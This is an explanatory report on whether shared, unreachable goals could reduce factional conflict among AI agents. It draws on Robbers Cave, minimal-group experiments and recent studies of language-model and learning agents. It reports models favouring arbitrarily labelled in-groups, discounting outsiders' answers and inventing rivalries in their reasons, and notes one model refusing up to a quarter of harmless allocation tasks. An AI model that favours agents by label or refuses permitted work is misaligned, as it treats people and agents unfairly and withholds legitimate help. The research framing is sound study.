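# Can Shared but Unreachable Goals Reduce Factional Conflict Among AI Agents?

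## The hypothesis and the experiments on people behind it

In social psychology, a superordinate goal, or shared goal, is one that two or more groups all want and none can reach alone. Experiments on people, especially one at an Oklahoma summer camp in 1954, suggest that rival groups become less hostile when they need each other to reach such a goal. The hypothesis is that groups of AI agents would also fight less if they had a shared goal, even one they could never reach.

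A shared goal that stays out of reach might keep groups dependent on each other indefinitely, whereas groups that have reached a goal no longer need each other for it. But groups might have no reason to cooperate if their effort never brings them any benefit. No published experiment appears to test the whole hypothesis on AI agents, so arguments for or against it have to rely on experiments on people, experiments that test parts of it on AI agents, and theory.

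The setting is an agent population, meaning several AI agents that share an environment and can affect or message one another. One of the two relevant kinds of agent is the language-model agent, a program built around a language model, which is a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. The surrounding software gives the model a task in words, messages from other agents and the results of its earlier actions, then carries out the action the model writes. Because the training text includes a great deal about teams, rivals and loyalty, such an agent may reproduce human group behaviour that nobody designed into it.

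A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. It observes a situation, acts, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts its policy, the rule that takes it from observations to actions, so as to collect more reward over time. It typically starts out with no information about people at all, and a group label is just one more input, which will affect its behaviour only if responding to it has paid. (The two kinds overlap, because developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models.)

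### Robbers Cave

The psychologist Muzafer Sherif ran the 1954 camp at Robbers Cave State Park, and *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1961) gives a nearly hour-by-hour account of it. The boys were eleven and twelve years old, strangers to one another, and alike in religion, schooling and family background. Sherif wanted them alike so that nobody could blame later hostility on differences they had brought with them.

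In the first stage, the staff kept two groups apart. Each group camped, cooked and swam by itself and acquired its own leaders, customs and name, the Rattlers or the Eagles. The groups then competed in a tournament. Bazar's *Journey to Robbers Cave* lists baseball, tug-of-war, touch football, tent pitching, skits and cabin inspection among the events, with pocket knives for the winners and nothing for the losers. Taunts grew into cabin raids. The Eagles burned the Rattlers' flag, and the Rattlers stole the jeans of the Eagles' leader, painted a slogan on them in orange and carried them as a flag.

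Before trying shared goals, the staff tried contact alone. Within two days they brought the groups together seven times, for activities such as meals, short films and firecrackers on the Fourth of July, without giving them a joint task. The boys sat with their own groups and traded insults, and several Rattlers dropped their pencils when they noticed the brand was "Eagle". The last meeting, a lunch, ended with the boys throwing rolls and mashed potatoes.

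That afternoon the staff cut off the drinking water by shutting the valve at the camp's tank and laying boulders over it. They also stuffed the tank's faucet with sacking, then announced that they needed about 25 people to find the fault. Search parties, each drawn from a single group, met at the tank and found it three-quarters full. Boys from both groups took turns trying to clear the faucet with their knives for over 45 minutes. As their interest faded, a Rattler suggested letting one of the Eagles' counsellors try, and the staff finished the job with wrenches.

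This episode comes closer than any other at Robbers Cave to the case of an unreachable goal, but the evidence is mixed. Boys who had drifted away from the faucet began catching lizards and carving whistles together across group lines before the water ran, so the first friendly mixing did not depend on success. But they had no reason to think the goal hopeless, since they knew the tank beside them was nearly full and a few drops had already come out. At supper that evening, with the water back on, the groups were throwing food at each other again.

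The next task was paying for a film. The staff offered to get *Treasure Island* for $15 but said the camp could not pay the full amount, and the boys haggled until each group agreed to put in $3.50. The boys then went on an overnight trip to a lake, where the truck that was to fetch lunch supposedly would not start. They tied the tug-of-war rope to its bumper and pulled. The first pull failed, but the、truck started on the second, with Rattlers and Eagles mixed on both lengths of the rope. When it stalled again before supper, they pulled it again with little discussion. On the last day, most of the boys asked to go home on one bus, and during a stop the Rattlers spent a $5 prize they had won on malted milks for all twenty boys.

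Sherif and colleagues questioned the boys after the tournament stage and again after the joint tasks:

| Share directed at the other group | Rattlers, before | Rattlers, after | Eagles, before | Eagles, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship choices | 6.4% | 36.4% | 7.5% | 23.2% |
| Choices of boys most disliked | 75% | 15% | 95% | 47.1% |

Ratings moved the same way. The share of unfavourable ratings that Rattlers gave Eagles fell from 53% to 4.5%, and the share that Eagles gave Rattlers from 76.9% to 22.6%. (One figure needs a small correction somewhere. The printed counts for the Eagles' final friendship choices, 41 inside the group and 15 outside, would make 26.8% rather than 23.2%. The difference changes nothing of substance.)

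These tasks all succeeded, which matters for the present question. The water ran, the film arrived and the truck started, which is unsurprising because the staff had planted the obstacles and the truck had been in working order all along. Sherif and colleagues credit the *series* of tasks, since a single one was not enough. Their explanation depends partly on success, because as procedures such as taking turns proved effective, boys who preferred the old hostility found it harder to get a hearing in their own group. Nobody at Robbers Cave tested whether the same would have happened after a week of failed tasks.

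### Does the definition require a reachable goal?

The definition of a superordinate goal does not clearly settle whether an unreachable goal can count as one. *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* (Sherif, 1958) defines superordinate goals as ones that are "compelling and highly appealing" to members of two or more groups in conflict and that the groups cannot attain separately. It then describes them as "goals attained only when groups pull together."

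"Only when" means that the groups must pull together to attain the goal, not that pulling together guarantees it. An unattainable goal meets this condition trivially, because it is never attained without joint effort. So, if the definition is read literally, two rival villages that both long for a perpetual-motion machine have a superordinate goal.

Sherif probably didn't have unreachable goals in mind. The gloss is most naturally read as implying that joint effort is enough to reach the goal, although the definition leaves this open. The camp staff also designed the experiment so that the boys would believe joint effort was enough. In their plan for the water shortage, Sherif and colleagues described a deprivation that cooperation between the groups could relieve, "so it appeared to them". Agents with an unreachable goal could hold the same belief as long as they don't know the goal is unreachable,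 which is different from knowing that they will fail.

### How much weight the camp can bear

Robbers Cave was the third of three camps, and the only one where the researchers got as far as using shared goals to end a conflict. At the first, in Connecticut in 1949, they combined the rival groups into one team against an outside softball team. Sherif later described this common-enemy approach as effective. According to Bazar, however, the peace was temporary, and the groups had not resolved their conflict when the camp ended.

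The 1953 camp in New York State never completed its conflict stage. *The view from the boys* (Perry, 2014), which draws on interviews with former campers and staff, describes what happened. The boys had made friends before the staff split them into two teams. When one team won a game and congratulated the losers on their sportsmanship, a counsellor called them "soft". Staff pulled down a tent, hoping one group would blame the other. The boys were already spreading a rumour that the camp was an experiment in making them fight. Then one of them found a staff notebook full of observations, and Sherif stopped the study.

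The staff of the 1953 study never got as far as introducing a shared goal, so it isn't quite the failed replication of Robbers Cave that people sometimes call it. The study failed earlier, at producing hostility, which indicates that rivalry over prizes does not reliably turn children into enemies. Perry's evidence suggests that the 1954 result at Robbers Cave took quite a lot of pushing. Sherif's colleague O. J. Harvey picked athletic boys on the theory that they would be more competitive. The staff inflated scores to keep the rivalry intense, and they let the Eagles win because they feared that the homesick Eagles would fall apart if they lost.

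If adults were encouraging the conflict, part of the peace may have come from their stopping. Sherif had no comparison pair of hostile groups that spent the same final days without joint tasks, so nobody can separate the effect of the tasks from the end of the tournament, the change in the staff's behavior, or the passage of time. The food fights stopped because the cook told the boys that cleaning up left her no time to make good meals, not because of any shared goal. The failed contact stage is partial evidence that the end of the tournament wasn't enough, since it also came after the tournament and brought no peace, but it lasted less than two days. Robbers Cave is therefore good evidence that a shared goal can accompany a steep fall in hostility between groups of people, but rather weak evidence about how much of the fall the goal caused.

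### Favouritism with nothing to fight over

The Rattlers and the Eagles were competing for knives and had a burned flag to avenge. Henri Tajfel, a psychologist at Bristol, wanted to know whether people would favour their own group without a prize or a grievance. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 1971, teenagers said whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and then each learned privately which group he or she was in. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, explains that the groups were actually assigned at random. The members never met as groups and did not know who else was in theirs. Each then divided money between two other people, knowing only their code numbers and groups. They could never give money to themselves.

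Brown reproduces two of the payment sheets in *Prejudice*. Suppose a member of the Kandinsky group is given one of them and must pick one of its thirteen columns. The leftmost column gives 19 points to a fellow Kandinsky member and 25 to a Klee member. Each step to the right takes 1 point from the Kandinsky recipient and 2 from the Klee recipient. After *k* steps, the in-group recipient gets 19 − *k*, the out-group recipient gets 25 − 2*k*, and the in-group's lead is *k* − 6.

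| Steps to the right | In-group recipient | Out-group recipient | Total | In-group's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 25 | 44 | −6 |
| 6 | 13 | 13 | 26 | 0 |
| 7 | 12 | 11 | 23 | +1 |
| 12 | 7 | 1 | 8 | +6 |

Someone who cared only about the in-group's winnings would stay at the far left, as would someone who wanted the largest total. The average choice was between six and seven steps from there. The teenagers gave up 6 or 7 points that their own group's member could have had, and in return the other group's member did not come out ahead.

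Brown interprets this as a drive to maximise the difference between the groups. But the average choice is only slightly past perfect equality, so ordinary fairness could explain most of the movement on this sheet. A second sheet separates the two explanations better. Every column on it adds up to 23 points, so the most even split is 12 to 11. Members of the Klee group chose, on average, between 14 to 9 and 13 to 10 in favour of their own group. This bias is modest, since the sheet allowed 18 to 5, but fairness can't explain it.

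Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, report that favouritism appeared even when experimenters told people outright that the grouping was random, so the group name was an arbitrary label that carried no information about ability, interests or past conduct. Favouritism also appeared in a sharing task where every point people gave away was one they could have kept. They kept relatively less for themselves when the other recipient was from their own group. The basic effect has held up well since. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues describe a 2025 study that found it in all twenty countries examined, though at varying strength.

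One of two serious objections is that people who have just been given a group label, and nothing else to go on, may guess that the experimenter wants them to use it. *Manufacturing Pessimism* makes a version of this objection, noting that participants could not draw on merit, need or earlier dealings as they would in ordinary life. Tajfel and Turner reply that only a tiny minority of participants, when questioned afterwards, had any idea of the hypothesis. They add that critics would still have to explain why a hint produces favouritism so much more easily than it produces cooperation or random choice.

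The other, more serious objection is that the participants' own payments depended on how other people filled in their sheets, so favouring one's own group could be a bet on getting favours back. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* describes how Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues repeated the experiment but gave some allocators a fixed payment that no one else's choices could affect. Among those allocators, the favouritism disappeared. *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm* describes another experiment, in which favouritism stopped when people heard that the out-group had been favouring them. If these results are right, the groups in Tajfel's experiment had no conflict of interest, but their members had, or thought they had, something to gain from favouring their own group, and they used the group labels to judge who would favour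 them.

### Bias, faction and conflict

The choices people made on Tajfel's payment sheets differ in kind from the raids at Robbers Cave, not just in intensity. Much of the difficulty in applying this literature to AI agents comes from treating three different things as one.

In-group favouritism, or bias for short, means treating members of one's own group better only because they are members. A single agent can show bias in one decision. A faction is a cluster of agents that deal and agree mainly with each other along group lines, so it is a pattern in the relations among many agents. Factional conflict occurs when factions harm each other or block an outcome that would be better for all of them.

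Tajfel measured bias. His participants had no dealings with one another, so they could not form factions, and they had no way to raid anybody. People who favour their own group, for instance by giving a teammate an extra point, may still be unwilling to harm another group. Otten (2016), in *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact in research*, notes that group labels alone no longer have a reliable effect when people hand out punishments instead of benefits. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues report mixed findings on this, so it may not be a firm rule.

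The inference also fails in the other direction. By the end of Robbers Cave, the shared goals had ended the open conflict, but much of the clustering remained, especially among the Eagles. The camp had eleven Rattlers and nine Eagles. If the boys had picked friends without regard to group, Rattlers would have chosen Eagles about 47% of the time (9 of the 19 other boys), and Eagles would have chosen Rattlers about 58% of the time. The actual figures were 36% and 23%.

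The gaps may be even wider for AI agents. A language-model agent that splits 100 points 60 to 40 in favour of its own colour has shown only bias. Reinforcement-learning agents might cluster because they have learned compatible habits, without favouring anyone. Two sets of agents might fight over a scarce resource even if nobody had labelled them.

### Four premises

The hypothesis needs all of the following to be true:

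1. **Agents take sides without any conflict of interest.** In people this rests on Tajfel's experiment and its successors, subject to the doubt about expected favours. If AI agents ignore arbitrary labels, a shared goal has no label-based bias to cure, although it might still help where agents have real grounds for a quarrel.

2. **A goal that needs both groups weakens this side-taking.** Robbers Cave is the classic support, but it does not quite fit the premise. Tajfel found a *label effect*, the favouritism that a visible label produces before the agents have any history together. The hostility that Sherif reduced came after a tournament and several raids, so it was in large part a *history effect*, the further favouritism that appears once agents have seen how the groups treat each other. A remedy for one need not be a remedy for the other.

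3. **The goal does this without being reached.** Robbers Cave offers only the lizard-catching and whistle-carving by the water tank, which began before the water ran. Later psychologists did run experiments in which groups cooperated and failed, and those bear on the premise much more directly.

4. **The mechanism at work in people, or an equivalent, exists in AI agents.** Psychologists disagree about what the mechanism is. One candidate is a common identity, in which people come to see the members of both groups as members of one larger group; others give more weight to friendly contact, or to the plain fact that each side needs the other. A language-model agent could have picked up any of these patterns from human writing. For a reinforcement-learning agent that has never processed a sentence about people, the equivalent would have to come out of the rewards, and a goal that it never reaches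 may never pay it any.

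## Whether AI agents take sides over arbitrary labels

The first of the four premises is the easiest to test. A researcher can split agents into two groups with invented names, give them nothing to compete for, and record how they treat members of each group. Several researchers did this with language-model agents in 2026, and a team from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto had already done something similar with reinforcement-learning agents. Both kinds of agent can take sides over a meaningless label, but the causes are so different that calling it the same bias is a little misleading. Some of the newest language models don't take sides at all in the simplest version of the test.

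### Kappas and Tilons

Lee (2026), in *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, built a society of 20 agents, all running on the same language model. Ten carried the label Kappa and ten the label Tilon. Each agent's prompt described the setting as "an ongoing social environment" and included a short personality (such as "diplomatic and fair") and a running summary of the agent's past dealings. It contained no explanation of what the groups were and no mention of any rivalry between them.

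A run lasted 500 turns. On each turn one agent met a random other agent and picked one of six actions. The simulation also kept a score, between 0 and 1, for how far each agent trusted each of the others. All scores started at 0.5 and changed by fixed rules:

| Action | Actor's trust in partner | Partner's trust in actor |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Compliment | +0.15 | +0.15 |
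| Offer an alliance | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Neutral reply | 0 | 0 |
| Gossip about a third agent | −0.05 | 0 |
| Criticise | −0.15 | −0.15 |

Gossip also subtracts 0.05 from the partner's trust in the agent being discussed. So "trust" here is a tally of what the agents did to each other. Lee never asked the models how much they trusted anyone, although each agent saw its own scores in every prompt.

Lee's measure of favouritism is an agent's average trust in its own group minus its average trust in the other. With *t*(*i*, *j*) for agent *i*'s trust in agent *j*, and groups of ten:

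bias(*i*) = (1/9) × [sum of *t*(*i*, *j*) over the 9 others in *i*'s group] − (1/10) × [sum of *t*(*i*, *j*) over the 10 agents in the other group]

There were four conditions. With labels hidden, an agent never saw anyone else's label. With labels visible, it saw its own, its partner's, and one beside each of the 19 names in its list of trust scores. The scarce condition was the same, except that an agent could cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of its own turns. Lee added a header-only condition because 21 labels in every prompt is rather a lot of reminding. There the agent saw only its own label and its partner's. Six open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), went through each condition 20 times. The average biases were:

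| Model | Hidden | Visible | Scarce | Header-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | −0.003 | +0.100 | +0.062 | +0.070 |
| Falcon 3 10B | −0.002 | +0.046 | +0.043 | +0.022 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | −0.003 | +0.038 | +0.013 | +0.029 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.002 | +0.033 | +0.009 | +0.010 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.006 | +0.033 | +0.031 | +0.025 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.005 | +0.014 | 0.000 | +0.004 |

When labels were hidden, the bias was indistinguishable from zero. Visible labels and the bare header each raised it by a statistically significant amount in all six models. The bare header produced between 34% (Llama) and 80% (Mistral) of the effect of visible labels.

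Two consecutive turns from a Qwen3 run show the sort of choice behind the averages. A Kappa agent met two partners that differed only in name and label, and it trusted both at exactly 0.50. It gave the first, a Tilon, a neutral greeting, then complimented the second, a fellow Kappa.

### How a small gap adds up

The trust figures depend heavily on the simulation's rules, so the agents' actions are useful evidence too. When labels were visible, Llama's agents complimented members of their own group about 12 percentage points more often than outsiders, who got more neutral replies. OLMo's agents cooperated with their own side about 6 points more often. Qwen3 had the widest gaps, at 15 points for compliments and 16 for cooperation, and its agents also gave outsiders neutral replies 30 points more often.

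Lee's abstract puts these gaps at 5 to 16 points, while the results section puts them at 6 to 30. Most of the difference seems to come from whether one counts friendly or neutral actions. The main results table avoids this problem by reporting changes in trust instead. An average meeting added between 0.011 (OLMo) and 0.054 (Qwen3) more trust within a group than across groups.

The size of the resulting bias can mostly be calculated from the gap in compliments. Twenty agents make 190 pairs, so in 500 turns each pair meets about 2.6 times. A compliment adds 0.15 to the trust on both sides. Each extra percentage point of compliments for the in-group should therefore add 2.6 × 0.15 × 0.01, or about 0.004, to the bias. Llama's 12-point gap should produce a bias of nearly 0.05, but the observed bias was 0.033. Some shortfall is expected because trust scores can't go above 1, and agents that compliment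 almost everyone will often reach that limit.

Lee's calibration gives a figure three times as high, 0.012 per percentage point. That looks wrong, because it would predict a bias of about 0.14 for Llama. Lee gets a prediction of 0.064, which is closer to the observed value, only by using a gap of 5.3 points from the scarce condition, where Llama's bias was 0.009. None of this affects the main finding, since the agents did treat the two groups differently. But the size of Qwen3's bias, +0.100, depends as much on the 500 turns and the 0.15 bonus as on the model. The bias was still growing when the runs ended, so a longer run would have produced a larger number from the same behaviour. Lee also says that the trust scores are products of the simulation and won't transfer directly to real deployments.

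### Favouritism without a fight

When the labels became visible, the agents gave outsiders neutral replies where they would have complimented insiders, but criticism and gossip did not increase in any model. Counting the actions in the logs without checking who received them would have shown little sign of bias.

In runs with the Falcon model, visible labels lowered trust across groups but did not raise it within them. Average trust within groups was 0.670, nearly the same as the overall average with hidden labels (0.671), while trust across groups fell to 0.624.

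The agents showed only faint signs of forming factions. Lee counted two agents as linked when their average trust in each other was at least 0.6, then measured whether links ran mainly between agents with the same label. Positive scores mean clustering by label, and only Qwen3 (+0.093) and Falcon (+0.083) scored above zero. The other four models showed favouritism but did not form clusters by label.

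In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of when this kind of bias turns into factions. They simulated 100 simple learning agents that exchange yes-or-no opinions and come to trust whoever agrees with them. Each agent carries an arbitrary label, A or B, and some are prejudiced. When a message agrees with a prejudiced agent's view to degree *h*, the agent reacts as if the agreement were *h* + *b* if the sender shares its label and *h* − *b* if the sender doesn't.

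Even with no prejudice, these populations split into two camps, but the camps were unrelated to the labels. Whether the camps matched the labels depended on the size of *b* and the share of prejudiced agents. When *b* was very large, trust followed the labels regardless of the agents' opinions. These agents are far simpler than language models, but when Caticha and colleagues tested their trust rule on a real language model, its trust moved in the predicted direction in 86% of 712 tests. If the theory is roughly right, a small bias like the ones Lee measured might not create label-based factions, but it could if enough agents share it.

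The scarce condition was meant to test Sherif's idea that pressure on resources makes groups more hostile. It did not raise the bias in any model, and all six averages were somewhat lower. This is weak evidence against Sherif, though, because each agent had its own budget and neither group could gain at the other's expense. Compliments remained free and built nearly as much trust as cooperation did, so an agent that had used up its budget could still be friendly. The budget may even have reduced the bias mechanically, by blocking some of the cooperation that Qwen3's agents had been directing to their own group.

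### Are the models just playing along?

Tajfel's critics suspected that his participants used the labels because they guessed they were supposed to. This concern is, if anything, more serious for language models, whose training data probably includes descriptions of Tajfel's experiments. Lee tried to address it with a second set of runs, in which the prompt told the agents that group cohesion could bring advantages and that competition between the groups mattered. Lee reasoned that if the models had only been responding to a hint, this stronger hint should have increased their bias. Instead, the effect was weaker in four of the six models and almost vanished in three of those, with the bias at +0.004 for Llama and Gemma and −0.001 for Mistral.

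This result is less decisive than it sounds, because under the louder prompt the agents in those three models' runs gave compliments on 98 to 99% of turns, which left them little room to show favouritism. The other three models used a wider range of actions, so they allow a fairer comparison, but their results were mixed. Qwen3's bias halved, while Falcon's and OLMo's rose slightly. Qwen3 also began to gossip, more often when dealing with outsiders, which is the closest these runs came to hostility. Lee therefore shows that the models don't need an explicit hint to take sides, but they may still be responding to an implicit one.

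Lee also had the models give a one-sentence reason for each action. When labels were visible, between 7% and 31% of the reasons mentioned a label. A Qwen3 agent explained a neutral reply by writing "Since we are from rival groups", although the prompt contained no mention of a rivalry.

Lee takes such sentences as evidence that the models deliberately reason about group membership. But the required output format put the action before the reason, and language models write in order, so the reason justified a choice the model had already written down. The invented rivalry is still interesting because the model was given only two group names and added the kind of story people usually tell about groups.

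Lee has probably revised the paper since May, because Caticha and colleagues cite it under a newer title. A bigger limitation is that all six models are small, and most date from 2024. They are far less capable than the systems companies now deploy as agents.

### One-shot choices

Lee's second paper, *Toward a Social Psychology of AI* (2026), uses a design closer to Tajfel's payment sheets. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) reports that Lee sorted the agents into arbitrary groups and had them make a single allocation among peers they had never dealt with, at no cost to themselves. Lee concludes in the paper's subtitle that the agents "reproduce human-like minimal-group bias".

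Chen's experiments include a task of the same kind, with 15 OpenAI models and three from Anthropic. The model splits ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and can't keep any. Showing the labels widened the gap in favour of the model's own group by 9.6 points out of a possible 10 for GPT-5.6 Terra, and by 9.2 for GPT-5.4. Calling this bias "human-like" understates it, because Tajfel's teenagers gave their own group only slightly more than an even split.

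GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 split the points evenly, showing no label effect. General improvement in models doesn't seem to explain this, because GPT-4.1 nano, one of the weakest models tested, had a label effect of only 1.6 points, far below Terra's. The cause is probably something more specific in how developers trained the even-handed models.

Chen also found that the label effect shrinks sharply when the giver has to give something up, so the very large gaps arise partly because agents lose little or nothing by taking sides in this task. Some models also don't do the task reliably. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that the open model gpt-oss-120B refused up to 24% of such allocations.

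### Whom a model believes

Labels also affect whose answers a model accepts. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open models questions with one correct answer, along with the answers of seven supposed peers who all agreed on the same wrong one. In some trials, one added sentence told the model that it belonged to Group Blue, and the peers carried the label Blue or Green. The researchers counted how often the model dropped the answer it gave when alone and adopted the peers' wrong one. They compare their results with a 1990 experiment on people by Dominic Abrams and colleagues:

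| Who gave the wrong answer | People | Models, answering directly | Models, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers with no group label | 32% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| The participant's own group | 58% | 16.4% | 8.0% |
| The other group | 8% | 4.2% | 4.8% |

The pattern resembles the one in humans, on a smaller scale. As with Falcon in Lee's simulation, the label mostly worked against outsiders, lowering the Greens' influence by 9 points and raising the Blues' by only 3. When Soffer and colleagues swapped the colours, the results hardly changed.

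In this experiment, ignoring outsiders made the models more accurate because the outsiders were always wrong. But the models ignored them without checking their answers, so they would presumably discount a correct outsider just as readily. When a single outsider gave the correct answer against a wrong majority from the model's own group, the model even became more likely to side with its group. Conformity rose from 16.7% to 21.4%, averaged over three ways of dividing the groups (by colour, by AI against human and by model family).

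When the model works through the problem before it answers, the gap between following its own group and following the other falls from about 12 percentage points to about 3. That is encouraging for agents that reason before they act, but these questions had a correct answer to reason towards, unlike a decision about whom to compliment.

### "We are" and "They are"

If a model treats Kappas and Tilons differently when both names are made up, it probably learned to do so from its training text. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) had 77 language models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are" or "They are", and compared their tone. The "We" sentences were 93% more likely to be positive, and the "They" sentences were 115% more likely to be negative (Iyer, 2024, *New Research Finds Large Language Models Exhibit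 Social Identity Bias*).

The preprint of the study, *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023), covers 56 models and finds clear biases in nearly all the raw models but only some of those fine-tuned to follow instructions, which is the type people use as agents. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2026) extends the result to Mandarin and finds that instruction tuning often narrows the difference in tone there too, although the difference in toxicity tends to persist.

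Hu and colleagues also strengthened or removed the bias in GPT-2, a small early model, by training it further on different text. Devitt adds in *AI Mirrors Human Bias* that removing expressions of in-group solidarity from the training text also reduced the models' hostility towards out-groups. These results are good evidence that the bias comes from what people write.

The sentence-completion result from Hu and colleagues is much weaker evidence about how agents will behave. A model that completes "They are" has not joined a group, has no partner and isn't dividing anything between people. English speakers may write "they are" more often when they're complaining, and a model could learn that pattern without ever treating a Tilon worse than a Kappa. Hu and colleagues do establish that models have learned patterns that favoritism could build on, so Lee's results shouldn't be very surprising.

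### Agents that start from nothing

Reinforcement-learning agents allow a cleaner test of where group bias can come from than people do, because a researcher controls all of the agents' experience. *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* (Koster, Duenez-Guzman and colleagues, 2025) uses such agents to address an old dispute in psychology. Some theories hold that people are predisposed to favour their own group, perhaps through evolution, while others hold that ordinary learning is enough. Experiments on people have trouble separating the two explanations, because even a participant given a brand-new label has a human brain and a lifetime of experience.

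Koster and colleagues trained agents that saw only raw pixels and began with no concept of a group and no built-in preference for anyone. The agents still developed a bias, even though the groups differed only in an arbitrary colour.

The agents' bias depended on both familiarity and reward. Having more experience with one colour than the other was not enough; the agents also had to come to associate what they saw with reward through their interactions. The bias did not simply mirror the imbalance in their experience. Enough good experiences could overcome the bias, but unlearning it took longer than acquiring it.

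It may seem odd that a colour should matter if partners of both colours are equally good. A toy calculation shows how it can happen (the networks in the study are far more complicated). Suppose an agent keeps an estimate *V* of how rewarding it is to deal with each colour. Both estimates start at 0, and after each meeting the agent moves the relevant one a tenth of the way towards the reward *r* that it received:

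*V* ← *V* + 0.1 × (*r* − *V*)

Every meeting gives the agent a reward of 1, whatever its partner's colour. Early on, the agent meets blue partners 50 times and red partners 5 times. Its estimated reward is then 0.995 for blue and 0.41 for red, so it prefers blue even though the actual rewards were the same.

The same calculation suggests that the bias might be slow to go away, because an agent that avoids a group gets little evidence that would change its estimate of that group. The agent needs about 24 more good meetings with red to raise its estimate of red to 0.95. If it chooses red only one time in ten, those meetings will take about 240 turns, whereas blue reached 0.95 in 29 meetings. This may not be the reason for the slow unlearning that Koster and colleagues observed, since a neural network can be slow to revise what it has learned for other reasons.

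An earlier experiment, *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents* (2021), also suggests that familiarity affects how agents group. The researchers trained ten agents together and another ten without companions for 1,200 episodes, then tested them all in the same space. Only the agents trained together moved as a group. The agents learned by reinforcement and had built-in curiosity, but no built-in preference for company. However, staying close to familiar companions doesn't necessarily mean treating outsiders worse.

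### Absorbed bias and learned bias

Lee and Chen measured in-group favouritism in the strict sense, as this report defines it. The language models had no previous experience with the Kappa group. They could respond to the label immediately because they had learned a general pattern about "my group" and "the other group" that works with any name. That is also why swapping Blue and Green made so little difference to Soffer and colleagues' results.

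The blank-slate agents have no such pattern. They favour a colour that has brought them good results, which looks like loyalty as long as each agent is raised among others of its own colour. On this account, a red agent raised among blue ones should prefer blue. An untrained agent also shows no label effect at first meeting, because nothing has yet led it to favour any colour. The experiment by Koster and colleagues therefore shows only that reinforcement-learning agents can come to *act* as if they took sides over an arbitrary label, without membership itself meaning anything to them.

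The two biases also call for different remedies. Hiding the labels eliminated the language models' bias, and having the models reason first removed most of it in the conformity test. For a blank-slate agent, the known remedy is much more good experience with the unfamiliar colour. Its bias is in a sense the more reasonable of the two, because it comes from a lopsided sample and a better sample corrects it. Llama's agents began withholding compliments from strangers before they had any experience to base this on.

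In practice, biases absorbed from text and biases learned from experience may be hard to separate, since a language-model agent that works alongside others for weeks adds its own experience to what it absorbed. But the distinction affects what a shared goal could do. A sentence in the prompt about a common purpose might change an absorbed bias straight away, because the model has read plenty of stories in which rivals join forces. That sentence has no effect on an agent that doesn't read, so the goal has to change which agents it meets or the rewards it gets from meeting them.

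## What sustains the bias and what removes it without a shared goal

Language-model agents that favour their own colour may have something like a group identity, so that being a Blue matters in itself, or each may just copy what it has seen the Blues do. These explanations are hard to tell apart from the agents' behaviour, but they call for different remedies. If the cause is identity, telling the agents that they all belong to one larger team might end the favouritism. If they are imitating each other, the announcement should achieve little until they see others behave differently, and showing them agents that treat all colours equally should work even without a shared goal.

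The best evidence on what sustains the bias comes from Chen and points mostly to imitation, although some of what Chen calls conformity could equally be agents returning favours.

### Ten rounds of sharing, then a test

Each of Chen's basic societies had eight agents, A1 to A8, in two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. The group names switched between societies so that neither could acquire a meaning. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. Each allocation added a line, including the group names, to the logs of the agents involved. A Gold agent might read that A7, a Blue, had given it 4 points and given A2, another Blue, the other 6. After ten rounds, an agent's log, called its history, had about thirty such lines.

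Each agent then made a series of separate decisions, with no memory of earlier ones. The conditions came in pairs that differed in one respect. Favouritism is the points given to the in-group candidate minus those given to the out-group candidate. The label effect is how much the labels add to favouritism when there is no history, and the history effect is how much more the log adds when the labels are already present.

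Chen ran all this both as a costless task, where the agent must give away all ten points, and as a costly allocation, where it may keep as many as it likes. The whole project took about 4,400 societies and 3.3 million calls to 18 models. Ten of the models show the range of results, in points out of 10:

| Model | Label effect, costless | Label effect, costly | History effect, costless | History effect, costly |
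|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.55 | 0.31 | −1.26 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 3.80 | 1.81 | 1.78 | 2.45 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 0.76 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 1.27 | 5.29 | 7.21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
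| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

For GPT-4.1 mini, the label alone produces a gap of 6.23 points when giving is free, and ten rounds of history add almost nothing. When the model can keep points, the label effect drops to 1.84 and the history effect rises to 3.77. Most of the other models change in the same direction. Of the 15 OpenAI models, 13 have a positive history effect when they can keep points, and for 11 of them it is about 3.5 points or more.

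When agents can't keep points for themselves, part of the label effect comes from one sentence in the prompt telling the agent that it will receive nothing either way. With that sentence, agents gave all ten points to one side more than half the time. Without it, they did so 25% of the time, and they never did so when they could keep points. Chen suggests that having nothing at stake encourages the model to act out its group membership.

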